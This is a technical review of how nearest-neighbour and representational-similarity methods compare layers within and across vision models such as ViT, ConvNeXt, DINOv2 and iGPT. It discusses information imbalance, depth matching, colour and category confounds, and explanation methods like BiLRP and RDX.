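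Suppose instead that f changes the difference between any two images by at most a fraction ε of their distance. Every distance then changes by at most that fraction, and two images can swap places in a neighbour list only if the ratio of their distances from the query is below

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} .$$

For ε = 0.05, the limit is about 1.11. Images at distances of 1.00 and 1.20 keep their order, but those at 1.00 and 1.05 may swap. Many images in a large pool can lie within such a narrow range, so residual connections make a high overlap more likely but do not guarantee it.

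In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) found that the input each layer of a small vision transformer carried forward unchanged was large compared with what the layer added to it. For most images, the representations in adjacent layers pointed in similar directions, but the additions accumulated over many layers, so the representations in distant layers were almost at right angles. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10, its late layers had similar representations, but when it was trained on ImageNet, the representations kept changing throughout its depth. A harder task can therefore lead more layers of the same architecture to change the representation.

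Jiang and colleagues also trained simple nine-layer networks with and without residual connections. They conclude that the connections keep layers from rotating the representation. Such a rotation would not change the neighbour lists.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) trained several ViTs, each with the residual connections missing from one block. The layers before that block then had very little similarity to the layers after it. Because the experiment removed the connections on purpose, this is good evidence that residual connections cause much of the similarity between layers in a normal ViT. The experiment measured similarity with CKA, which ignores rotations, so removing the connections must have changed how the images were arranged relative to one another.

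The drop at layer 142 of ResNet152 shows that change can be sudden even in a network with residual connections. These connections also let information bypass a layer, so a single layer may hold only part of the information the network has at that depth. DenseNets are convolutional networks in which each layer of a block receives the outputs of all the block's earlier layers. Doimo found that class share and overlap with the output went up and down inside these blocks, and rose steadily only when he measured them between blocks.

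Training also affects what a block adds. *Teaching Matters* (2022) used CKA to compare the two parts of the sum in the attention layers of several ViTs. The two parts stayed similar throughout DINO and MoCo, which learned without labels, but became very different from the middle layers onwards in a classifier and in CLIP. This can be consistent with the small differences that Mahaut and Baroni found between the middle and late layers of their ViT, because CKA ignores the size of the two parts, and a small addition has little effect on the neighbours even if it is very different from what is already there.

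The choice of vector can also affect the curve. According to *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, the residual connections in ViT mainly preserve the class token in the lower layers and the patch vectors in the higher ones. Overlap between adjacent layers may therefore peak early in the network when calculated from the class token, but late when calculated from the average of the patch vectors.

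## Comparing different models at the same relative depth

The scores used to compare layers within one model can also be used to compare layers between two models, to show whether the models process images in corresponding stages. Every layer of one model has to be compared with every layer of the other, because a layer's best match may be at a different relative depth.

### Reading the grid

The scores form a grid with one row for each layer of model A and one column for each layer of model B. ViT has 24 layers and DINOv2 has 40, so their grid has 960 cells. Information imbalance requires two grids, one for ViT predicting DINOv2 and one for DINOv2 predicting ViT. Pairs of layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 12 of ViT and layer 20 of DINOv2, lie on each grid's diagonal.

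If both models go through similar stages at a similar pace, the lowest imbalances lie along the diagonal. If one model reaches the same stages earlier, they lie along a curve to one side of the diagonal. A block of low values means that several consecutive layers in A resemble several consecutive layers in B, so no layer in the block has a clear match. If the values in a row are about the same, that layer of A predicts every layer of B about equally well.

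The position of the lowest value in a row shows which layer matches best, and the value shows how good the match is. Suppose a middle layer of A predicts an early, a middle and a late layer of B with imbalances of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.60. The middle layer of B is the best match, but in a pool of 10,000 images, an image's nearest neighbour in A still has an average rank of 2,750 among its neighbours in that layer.

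Mahaut and Baroni print the full grids in an appendix. Their main figure plots selected rows as curves, each showing how well one early, middle or late layer of a model predicts every layer of another. The curves are smooth when a ConvNeXt layer predicts another model's layers and irregular when another model's layer predicts ConvNeXt's. Adjacent ConvNeXt layers differ so much that a layer that predicts one well may predict the next badly. When a ConvNeXt layer is the predictor, it stays fixed and only the other model's layers change along the curve. The contrast therefore comes from which model's layers vary, and doesn't show that either model holds more information.

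### The depth rule

Mahaut and Baroni found that, for most pairs of models, early layers best match early layers, middle layers match middle ones and late layers match late ones. The pattern also held among four sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, from 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and among three sizes of ViT, although the medium-sized ViT's middle and late layers were harder to predict. They judged this from the shape of the curves and did not count how many layers follow the pattern.

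The main printed example is a photograph of a sporting dog. In the early layers, all its neighbours have a green natural background, and in the middle layers they are four-legged mammals, often dogs. In the late layers of ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, they are all dogs, often of the same breed, and the three models share two of their three closest neighbours. In iGPT's late layers, the neighbours have no clear similarity in meaning to the query.

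Models also share some unexpected neighbours. For the geese on grass, the frisbee players appear at the middle layer of both ViT and ConvNeXt. For the same query, ConvNeXt and DINOv2 both return an orange dog and a flock of four black birds, and ConvNeXt and ViT both return a landing eagle. Two unrelated lists of nine from a pool of 100,000 would share 9 × 9/99,999 images on average, or about 0.0008, so even one shared photograph is far above chance. A shared photograph could still be a hub, an image that is a neighbour of many queries, and the paper prints too few queries to establish how common such matches are.

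*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), an astronomy study, compared each model with itself, using two views of the same objects. Of 103 grids, 63 had their highest agreement on the diagonal (the same stage in both views), and 83 had it there or one stage away. The highest agreement was on the diagonal in 34 of 36 grids for the Legacy Survey, but in only 14 of 36 for the James Webb telescope and 15 of 31 for COSMOS-Web. If the best match is often off the diagonal even when a network is compared with itself, a small shift between two different models is weak evidence that they process images in a different order.

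Relative depth also leaves much of the similarity between layers unexplained. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) predicts the similarity of two layers from the operations leading up to each. On ResNets and ViTs trained on small images, relative depth alone predicted similarity much less well than the full description of those operations. Some studies assume that layers should be matched by relative depth. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, for example, compares four models only at matching relative depths, so it can't show whether another pairing would fit better.

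Language models show a similar pattern. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the neighbours of 2,048 texts in 24 models and found a statistically significant diagonal for every pair of models. It is as if all the models went through the same sequence of arrangements, "stretched and squeezed" to fit their different numbers of layers.

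### iGPT has no matching stages

iGPT does not follow the depth rule. Any given layer of ViT, ConvNeXt or DINOv2 predicts all of iGPT's layers about equally well, so the curves are almost horizontal. This is unsurprising, because the imbalance between any two iGPT layers is at most 0.15. If an image's nearest neighbour hardly moves from layer to layer, a prediction that works for one layer works about as well for the rest.

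The level of the curves is more informative than their shape. For ViT and DINOv2, the early layer predicts iGPT best, while for ConvNeXt the early and middle layers do about equally well. iGPT's middle layers are especially close to the first five layers of ViT. By this measure, all of iGPT resembles the early part of the other models.

iGPT goes through a sequence of stages rather than stopping at an early one. Its class share and its score on pairs of photographs from the same class both rise and then fall over its depth. Mahaut and Baroni also report that iGPT predicts the other models best from its middle layers, where its neighbours are most similar in meaning. However, the differences between its stages are too small to change most images' nearest neighbours much, and its stages do not line up with those of the other models.

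### Why are DINOv2's late layers hard to predict?

After layer 33 of 40, DINOv2 becomes harder to predict from any of the other models. The imbalance is above 0.4 throughout these last layers and reaches 0.92 when an early layer of iGPT predicts layer 35. In the other direction, the imbalances are lower for two of the three models:

| Other model | Predicting DINOv2's late layers | Predicted by DINOv2's late layer |
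|---|---|---|
| iGPT | up to 0.92 | 0.6 or lower |
| ViT | about 0.6 | 0.4 or lower |
| ConvNeXt | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mahaut and Baroni conclude that DINOv2's late layers hold more information than the other models do, perhaps partly about colour and edges. For ViT, the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to average ranks of 3,000 and 2,000 among 10,000 images. But 0.4 is well above the near-zero score expected if DINOv2's late layer contained everything that determines ViT's neighbours. The equal scores for ConvNeXt don't support the conclusion either, though in high-dimensional spaces they are only weak evidence against it.

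Width, the number of values in each vector, is another possible explanation. Mahaut and Baroni say that DINOv2 is the largest model and has the widest layers. But iGPT has more parameters and also uses 1,536 numbers per image, and it shows the greatest asymmetry. Width alone also doesn't change an image's neighbours. If a layer listed each of its numbers twice, every Euclidean distance would grow by a factor of √2, so the order of the images would stay the same.

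What matters more is in how many independent directions the images vary. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, reduced the representations of each vision model to 300 numbers, so that differences in width could not affect the comparison. They then used a linear regression to predict one model's representations from another's. Models with a lower local intrinsic dimension, which is the intrinsic dimension measured among an image's near neighbours, agreed more with one another. If the local dimension is m, the distances to the first and the K-th neighbour have a ratio of roughly

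$$\frac{T_1}{T_K} \approx K^{-1/m} .$$

For K = 100, the distance to the nearest image is 0.40 times the distance to the hundredth in 5 dimensions and 0.91 times in 50. In 50 dimensions, the nearest image is therefore only 9% closer than the hundredth, so a small difference between two models can easily change which image is nearest. A rise in local dimension after layer 33 would make DINOv2 harder to predict. Yu and colleagues averaged the two directions of prediction, so we cannot tell from their results whether such a rise would also make prediction harder in one direction than in the other.

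Extra dimensions don't always contain useful information about the image. Suppose one layer represents only an image's average colour, while another represents the colour and an arbitrary number, such as the image's position in a shuffled file. Neighbours in the second layer have similar colours, so it predicts the first layer well. The first layer predicts the second badly, because images of the same colour can have very different file positions. This asymmetry comes from the file position, which is irrelevant to the picture.

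Acevedo and colleagues compared photographs in DINOv2 with their captions in two language models, and the asymmetry favoured the language models both times. The total amount of information does not easily explain this, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. The direction of an asymmetry therefore depends on which properties dominate the distances in each space, and does not reliably indicate how much information about the image each space contains.

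Hubs could also cause an asymmetry, because they do more harm in the predicting space than in the predicted one. If a few hubs are close to every image in the predicted space, they push the other images down by only a few ranks. But if a hub is the nearest neighbour of many images in the predicting space, its rank in the other space may be almost random. Let h be the share of images with such a hub as their nearest neighbour, and Δ the imbalance for the rest. The overall score is then

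$$\Delta_{\text{with hubs}} = (1-h)\Delta + h .$$

With Δ = 0.4 and h = 1/3, it is 0.6. If a third of the images in ViT had an unrelated hub as their nearest neighbour, that alone would produce the whole difference between the two directions.

It is unknown whether ViT has that many hubs, but DINOv2 seems to have relatively few. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubs in four image encoders, and a smaller DINOv2 with 1,024 numbers per image was the least affected. Even in that model, 10% of ImageNet images appeared in no other image's list of five nearest neighbours. Without hubs, the figure would be below 1%. The comparison did not include ViT, ConvNeXt or iGPT. A direct test of the explanation would be to count how often each image is a nearest neighbour in these models, then recalculate the imbalance without the hubs.

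A classifier may also pack the images of a class so tightly that their order as neighbours is arbitrary. Suppose a pool has 500 classes of 20 images, and ViT's nearest neighbour is a random image from the query's class. If DINOv2 also keeps each class together but orders its images differently, the average rank is about 10 in both directions and the imbalance is only 0.002. Tight packing in ViT creates a large asymmetry only if DINOv2 spreads the class out, for instance by background. A random image from the query's class could then have an average rank of 3,000 in DINOv2, which gives an imbalance of 0.6. If DINOv2's nearest neighbour still always came from the query's class, the imbalance in the other direction would remain 0.002.

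The measured value of 0.4 is far higher than that, so packing explains at most part of the difference for ViT. It also can't explain why iGPT, which learned without classes, shows the largest asymmetry, or why ConvNeXt, another classifier, shows none. Using one image per class would remove any arbitrary order within classes. Mahaut and Baroni's pool probably comes close to this already, since it draws 10,000 images from thousands of classes.

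The scores show at most that nearest neighbours in DINOv2's late layers depend on something that does not determine nearest neighbours in ViT or iGPT. Those two models may still represent it, but on a smaller scale than the properties that dominate their distances.

### Agreement in other comparisons of vision models

The 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared in 2024 were less varied than their number suggests, though the comparison is often used as evidence for broad agreement between models. Forty-nine were ResNet-18 networks trained with the same contrastive objective, which teaches a model to represent altered copies of a picture as similar and different pictures as dissimilar. These 49 differed only in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Another 11 were ResNet-50 networks with contrastive training, 17 were ViTs and one was an untrained network.

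The researchers used ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs, and counted a model as solving one of the 19 tasks if its accuracy was at least 80% of the best among the 78 models. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. But because so many of the models had the same architecture and objective, much of this trend may reflect the difference between training on photographs and training on synthetic images. Yu and colleagues found a similar trend with their regression score when they grouped vision models by accuracy on ImageNet.

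*Back into Plato's Cave* gives more recent values for ImageNet photographs. RSA was about 0.95 for two vision models of the same family and about 0.82 across families. The 0.82 comes from DINOv2 and DINOv3, which have similar training objectives, so it is weak evidence about how a transformer compares with a convolutional network, or about iGPT. When the researchers replaced the images of each class with their average, even the least similar pair of vision models reached 0.94. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore about how individual images differ from their class average.

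Two models can also have a high RSA but different nearest neighbours for many images. In the same paper, two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on the nearest neighbour for only 35% to 45% of the queries on Wikipedia images. The RSA comparison used different images and layers, but both comparisons were between models of one family, which should be the most likely to agree.

### Why a diagonal is weak evidence of a shared procedure

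A diagonal can appear even when two models process images in partly different ways. Both start from the same pixels, and if they perform similar tasks, they may group images similarly in their final layers. If each model also changes its arrangement of the images gradually, layers at the same relative depth tend to match.

To see this, describe a layer's arrangement by the similarities between all pairs of images, written as one long vector. Let p be the arrangement by pixels and q the arrangement by kind of object. Both models move from p to q, but model A takes a detour u and model B a different detour v. At relative depth t, their arrangements are

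$$a(t) = (1-t)p + tq + t(1-t)u$$

$$b(t) = (1-t)p + tq + t(1-t)v .$$

Suppose that p, q, u and v are at right angles to one another, that p and q have length 1 and that u and v have length 2. The cosine similarities between the two models are then as follows, with higher values for better matches:

| | Start of B | Middle of B | End of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of A | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Middle of A | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
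| End of A | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |

Every row has its highest value on the diagonal, so the depth rule holds in every case. But the detour accounts for a third of the squared length of each model's middle arrangement, and the two models' detours have nothing in common.

Larger differences would break the diagonal. In the example of the cubes and balls, one procedure sorts by shape first and the other by colour first. Halfway through, the first procedure has put a red cube with seven other cubes, and the second has put it with seven other red objects. Only three of these 11 different objects are with the red cube in both procedures, a Jaccard similarity of 0.27. By the end, the second procedure has left the red cube with only the three other red cubes, which gives a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43, to the first procedure's halfway pile. The first procedure's halfway pile therefore matches the end of the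 second procedure better than its middle. A clear diagonal is evidence against such a reversed order, but not against smaller detours.

Agreement in the first layers is the least informative, because both models have just received the same input. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) makes this point about language models. Their RSA agreement was 0.90 or higher before the first layer, but this came from the words the texts had in common, so the paper does not count it as evidence of shared processing. Agreement fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle layers and was about 0.65 at the last layer.

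A stricter test for vision models would look for neighbours that appear in the middle layers of both models but not among the pixel neighbours or the final-layer neighbours. These would suggest that both models group images at an intermediate stage in a way that the shared input and similar final groups cannot explain.

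## Finding out what neighbouring images have in common

Overlap and information imbalance measure how closely two layers' neighbours match, but not what the neighbours have in common with the query. The obvious way to find that out is to look at the pictures. In the late-layer lists for the sporting dog, Mahaut and Baroni noticed that the neighbours from iGPT and DINOv2 were all outdoors, mostly on grass of similar texture. ViT's neighbours had more varied backgrounds, and ConvNeXt's included logs and wooden floorboards. For a photograph of a vodka martini, DINOv2's neighbours tended to be pictures taken from above, while ConvNeXt's showed several types of cocktail glass.

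Such observations are a good source of guesses, but they depend on the choice of query. Suppose only 30% of the images in a pool have a neighbour list with an obvious theme. Someone who looks at 20 lists then has an 89% chance of finding at least four with a theme, enough for a page of convincing examples. If they instead picked four queries at random, all four lists would have a theme less than 1% of the time. Mahaut and Baroni print four queries and call the three in their appendix representative, but they don't explain how they chose the queries.

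Striking examples can also hide a difference between two models. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compared two versions of a small network they had trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, one with 94% accuracy and the other with 98%. A common way to summarise a representation is to break it into a few recurring patterns and show the images that fit each pattern best. This produced practically the same digits for both versions, because the two differed on ambiguous digits, which are never among the best fits.

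### Colour, edges and texture

To go beyond single examples, Mahaut and Baroni measured three low-level properties in 2,000 validation images from ImageNet-21K:

| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Edge density | share of pixels that a Canny detector, a standard edge-finding algorithm, marks as edges |
| Colour warmth | strength of red compared with blue, averaged over the image |
| Texture complexity | how much the changes in brightness between pixels vary, according to a Sobel filter |

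For each property, they kept the 100 images with the highest values, the 100 in the middle and the 100 with the lowest. This makes nine groups of 100, though an image can be in more than one. A sunset over the sea, for example, may be both warm and smooth. They then found each image's ten nearest neighbours among the selected images and counted how many shared at least one group with it.

They estimate that random neighbours would share a group 15.2% of the time. If the three properties were independent, the groups would contain about 770 different images, and the chance level would be 15.0%. If edge density and texture complexity always picked out the same images, the chance level would be 19%. The estimate is surprisingly close to 15.0%, given that edge density and texture complexity both measure changes in brightness, and it may assume independence. The early-layer results are far above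 both 15.0% and 19%.

In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of neighbours shared a group with the query. The share fell considerably in the later layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In iGPT, it rose to 51% in the middle layer, then declined slightly.

A neighbour counts as a match whichever property it shares with the image, so the total number of matches can stay the same while the shared properties change. Mahaut and Baroni therefore repeated the analysis for each property separately. Colour mattered a lot in every model, and most of all in iGPT. Edges and texture mattered much less in iGPT's early layers than in the other models' early layers, but their influence grew with depth. DINOv2 stayed within 5% of its initial values until the late layers.

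The selection of images makes these groups easier to separate than they would be in an ordinary pool, because most images with in-between values are missing. For example, few slightly less warm images are available to fill a very warm image's list. Ten neighbours are also more than 1% of such a small pool, so the test examines much coarser neighbourhoods than the printed lists do.

These results give only limited support to Mahaut and Baroni's suggestion that colour and edges help to make DINOv2's late layers hard to predict. If these properties were the main reason, iGPT should predict those layers relatively well, since its own neighbours depend so much on colour, but it predicts them worst. The fall in ViT and ConvNeXt also does not prove the abstract's claim that the classifiers have discarded low-level information, because colour may still be present in their late layers but have less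 effect on distances.

### What people call the objects

For the semantic test, Mahaut and Baroni used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs, each with one object marked by a red box. About 36 people typed a name for each object. Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, had other people check the names and published a corrected version.

Mahaut and Baroni drew 50 random images and found the ten nearest neighbours of each at an early, a middle and a late layer. For every pair of query and neighbour, they divided the number of names the two objects shared by the number of distinct names for either. This is the Jaccard similarity, applied to names instead of neighbours. The following examples use names that Silberer and colleagues print:

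| Names of one object | Names of the other | Shared | Distinct | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, duck | duck, bird | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| bird, duck, chicken | duck, bird | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| bear, polar bear, animal | dog, dalmatian | 0 | 5 | 0.00 |
| bear, polar bear, animal, ball, dog | dog, dalmatian, wheel, ornament, toy, statue | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |

The second and fourth rows compare the same objects as the rows above them but include names that the corrected version leaves out because the checkers rejected them or only one person had typed them. One person typing "chicken" lowers the first score by a third, and three people mistaking the bear for a dog create a match where there was none. The scores therefore depend on which version is used. According to *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024), the original collection has an average of 5.7 different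 names per object, whereas Silberer and colleagues report 2.2 after their corrections.

The score also doesn't depend on how many people used each name. Of the accepted names for the first object, 27 were "bird" and 8 were "duck", while for the second, 33 were "duck" and 3 were "bird". Adding up the smaller of the two proportions for each name would give a similarity of 0.31 instead of 1. This weighted score would be less sensitive to a single odd answer. Neither score treats related categories as similar, so a bear and a dog score 0, just as a bear and a table would.

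Semantic coherence measured this way rose with depth in ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. In iGPT, it was low in every layer but highest in the middle ones, which fits the peak in its class share. DINOv2's late layers had high semantic coherence but were also strongly influenced by low-level properties, so a layer can organise images by meaning and by low-level properties at the same time.

Low scores can be misleading because the names describe only the object in the box, while the model processes the whole photograph. The photographs come from *Visual Genome* (2016), whose images contain 21 marked objects on average. Two similar street scenes can score 0 if the box is around a motorcycle in one and a man's suit in the other. The test also uses only fifty queries, so the standard error of their average is about a seventh of the standard deviation between queries. This is small enough to detect a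 clear rise with depth, but less suited to detecting small differences between models.

### Separating colour from category

Grass is green, and many photographs of dogs show them on grass. A layer that groups images by background colour will therefore also put dogs near dogs. Suppose a pool contains 100 dogs and 100 cats, with 80 of the dogs and 20 of the cats on grass and the rest on sand. The query is a dog on grass. A matched pool would instead contain 50 images of each combination. The table shows what to expect from two extreme kinds of layer:

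| What the layer groups by | Original pool | Matched pool |
|---|---|---|
| background only | 80% dogs, 100% grass | 50% dogs, 100% grass |
| animal only | 100% dogs, 80% grass | 100% dogs, 50% grass |

A layer that ignores the animal still returns 80% dogs from the original pool, but its share of dogs drops to chance in the matched pool. A study could build such a pool from ImageNet by choosing images so that several categories have the same distribution of colour warmth. But matching gets harder with every additional property. Ten properties with two values each have 1,024 combinations, many of which will be rare or missing among real photographs.

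Matching also works only for properties that the researcher has thought of. Mahaut and Baroni's tests do not cover viewpoint, for example, although they noticed it in DINOv2's neighbours for the martini. The tests also leave out an object's position in the frame, which seemed to matter in the middle-layer lists for the dog.

Edited images allow a more direct comparison because the researcher can change one property and keep the rest fixed. For the geese on grass, the researcher could turn the lawn brown and search the same pool again, leaving out the original photograph. If an early layer now returned images with brown backgrounds while a late layer still returned the same geese, colour would explain the early neighbours but not the late ones. Repeating this for many images would give the average effect of colour at each layer.

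An edit can change the neighbours through side effects, such as an unnatural outline around the goose. The researcher should therefore make a second edit in the same area that shifts the lawn to another ordinary shade of green. Only the difference between the effects of the two edits is evidence about green and brown. Converting the whole pool to greyscale is simpler but less precise, since it removes colour from the animals as well as the lawn.

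### Which regions make two images similar

Another approach is to take a pair of neighbours and identify which parts of the two images make them similar. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called BiLRP, which divides the dot product of the two images' representations among pairs of regions, one from each image.

A very simple layer shows the idea. Suppose it represents an image by one number, the strength of the goose region plus twice the strength of the lawn region. If both strengths are 1 in both photographs, each representation is 3 and the dot product is 9:

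$$(1+2)(1+2) = \underbrace{1}_{\text{goose–goose}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{goose–lawn}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{lawn–goose}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{lawn–lawn}}$$

The two lawns account for four-ninths of the similarity and the two geese for only one-ninth.

Real networks are not linear, so BiLRP relies on an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes one number in the representation and divides it among the values in the layer before, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP applies LRP to every number in both representations and combines the results:

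$$R(x,x') = \sum_{m}\mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x)\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x')$$

Here φ_m is the m-th number in the representation, and ⊗ multiplies the contribution of each region in x by that of each region in x′. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that the underlying technique essentially replaces the network's calculations with linear approximations. The result is therefore an estimate that can vary with the propagation rule.

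Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, and BiLRP identified the matching pairs better than three simpler methods. They then applied it to VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. For two photographs of birds, much of the similarity came from the eyes. For another pair of images, much of the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one image, although one would expect the two large animals to match. Part of the similarity between frames from a video of a golfer came from a small red object in the grass.

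They also found that, for pairs of faces, the similarity at layer 17 came from many parts of the face, while at layer 31, the last before the classifier, it came mainly from the eyes or nose. A simple classifier trained to recognise 605 people was correct 62% of the time using layer 17 but only 19% using layer 31. Similarity can thus depend on fewer parts of an image at a later layer, which a list of neighbours would not show.

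BiLRP explains why two images have a high similarity score, but not why one of them is the other's nearest neighbour. If the lawn makes the query equally more similar to every image in the pool, it has no effect on their order. A better analysis would compare the nearest neighbour with an image that narrowly missed the list, by subtracting each query region's contribution to one similarity score from its contribution to the other. Even then, BiLRP would show only that the lawn matters. Finding out whether its colour or its texture is the reason would require an edited image.

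Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to look for cases where models correctly represent two images as similar, but for an irrelevant reason. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. In PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, the similarity between chest X-rays of Covid patients came from text printed on the images.

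Similar problems occurred with ordinary photographs. CLIP's similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks relied on a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained to match altered copies of the same image, relied on the truck. For photographs of people with fish, all three models responded to the people and not the fish. Neighbour lists of such images would look sensible, and the trucks would score highly on a test that compares the names of the objects.

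BiLRP pictures cover only a few pairs, so Kauffmann and colleagues checked the explanations by changing the test images. They trained simple classifiers on the representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added the logo to every image so that it no longer helped identify the class. As expected from the BiLRP results for the garbage trucks, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while SimCLR's fell only from 74.8% to 74.5% and Barlow Twins' stayed at 80.2%. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%.

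### Comparing models by concept

Explaining pairs one at a time is impractical for comparing whole models. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) proposes RSVC, a method for finding visual concepts that one model represents and another does not. A concept here is a pattern of values that recurs across many image patches, such as the pattern for a blue jay's tail.

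RSVC takes the images that a model assigns to one class and cuts them into patches. It then approximates the table A of the patches' representations as a product:

$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of W is a concept, and each column of U contains the strength of one concept in every patch. A regression then predicts these strengths from the second model's representations of the same patches. The similarity score for each concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

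To test RSVC, the researchers trained two networks on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added at a random position. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, so it helped to identify them. For the second, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it didn't help. Both networks were about 34% accurate, but RSVC found a concept for the square in the first network that had a similarity of about 0 to anything in the second. Two other concepts were very similar in both networks.

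In a comparison of a ResNet-50 with a small ViT, the ResNet had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The patches with the largest errors showed that predictions of this concept's strength from the ViT were too high for weights and gym equipment and too low for people around the equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn against looking only at the patches where a concept is strongest, because two models can have similar values for those patches and unrelated values for all the others.

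Their later method, RDX, works directly with neighbour ranks, so it is closer to the rest of nearest-neighbour analysis. It is the method they tested on the handwritten digits. For images i and j, it calculates

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r^A_{ij}-r^B_{ij}}{\min(r^A_{ij},\,r^B_{ij})}\right)$$

where r is the rank of j among the neighbours of i in each model and γ sets how quickly the values level off. A fall from rank 1 in A to rank 101 in B counts far more than one from 500 to 600, because dividing by the smaller rank gives −100 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. RDX then looks for groups of images that are close together in A but not in B and displays each group as a grid.

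Some of the groups help show whether a model is grouping images by colour or by category. Kondapaneni and colleagues used pictures of four kinds of maple to compare CLIP with a version trained further on photographs from the nature platform iNaturalist. The iNaturalist version had one group of red maple leaves in autumn colours and another of silver maple leaves, both green and autumn-coloured, so it separated the two species even where their leaves were similar in colour. CLIP grouped these images less tightly, and the researchers suggest that it may arrange them by something else, such as colour.

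Their comparison of DINO with its successor, DINOv2, is harder to interpret. DINOv2 separated tan gibbons from gibbons with white fur on their chins, whereas DINO mixed them. Since the two groups differ in colour, the separation could just as easily reflect fur colour as a more detailed representation of gibbons.

RDX does not require a list of properties in advance, but someone still has to look at each grid and decide what the images have in common. The researchers sometimes used a vision-language model to help, although this does not remove the problem of correlated properties. They found that only some of the differences in the maple comparison corresponded to differences in how well the models classified the species.

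## Separating the effect of architecture from that of training objective

The four models in Mahaut and Baroni's main comparison differ in several respects, so any difference in their results has several possible causes. For example, DINOv2's late neighbours depend more on colour and edges than ViT's do, which could be due to its training objective, its data or its size. Finding the cause requires pairs of models that differ in only one respect.

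### A two-by-two comparison

In their appendix, Mahaut and Baroni include models for all four combinations of the two architectures and two objectives, but do not analyse them as a set. The two additional models belong to the DINOv3 family, which has both transformer and ConvNeXt versions and is trained much like DINOv2.

| | Naming classes | Matching a teacher, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | ViT-B, 86.6 million parameters | DINOv3 ViT-B, 86.6 million |
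| Convolution | ConvNeXt-B, 88.6 million | DINOv3-ConvNeXt-B, 88.6 million |

These are the base-size versions, whose parameter counts differ by only 2%. At the next size up, the transformers have about 304 million parameters and the ConvNeXts 198 million.

Comparing the two models in a column shows the effect of architecture, and comparing the two in a row shows the effect of the objective. All four together can show whether one effect depends on the other. If Y is some measurement, such as how irregularly the neighbourhoods change from layer to layer, this interaction is

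$$(Y_{\text{conv, labels}} - Y_{\text{att, labels}}) - (Y_{\text{conv, teacher}} - Y_{\text{att, teacher}}) .$$

If the interaction between architecture and training objective is zero, switching from attention to convolution has the same effect under both objectives. If it is large, the effect of architecture depends on the objective and can't be stated without naming it.

The design leaves several things uncontrolled, including the training data. DINOv3 was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), while the classifiers were trained on ImageNet. Every comparison along a row therefore changes the data as well as the objective.

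Another problem is that DINOv3-ConvNeXt learned from a transformer. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) first trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters, then kept it fixed and trained smaller models, including the ConvNeXts, to match its output. This could make the two DINOv3 models more alike than they would be if the convolutional one had learned from a convolutional teacher.

ConvNeXt also resembles a transformer more than older convolutional networks do. Yu and colleagues list the features that its designers adapted from transformers, including large 7 × 7 filters, layer normalisation and a first step that cuts the image into patches. A small difference between ViT and ConvNeXt would therefore be weak evidence about how ViT compares with older convolutional networks such as ResNets.

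### Models with a common teacher

*The Platonic Universe* (2025) measured how much a teacher determines its students' neighbours, using pictures of about 1,670 galaxies, each photographed by both the Hyper Suprime-Cam on the ground and the James Webb telescope. The table shows the average share of neighbours that three of the DINOv3 transformers have in common with their teacher and with unrelated models.

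| Student | Teacher, ground | Unrelated models, ground | Teacher, Webb | Unrelated models, Webb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million parameters | 25.0% | 24.3% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| 300 million | 29.4% | 18.7% | 37.4% | 18.0% |
| 840 million | 29.3% | 15.0% | 40.5% | 16.0% |

At least in the ground-based images of galaxies, the smallest student shares barely more neighbours with its teacher than with unrelated models. Two models can therefore have different neighbours even if they share a teacher. Galaxies look very different from most of DINOv3's training images, so the overlap could be higher for everyday photographs.

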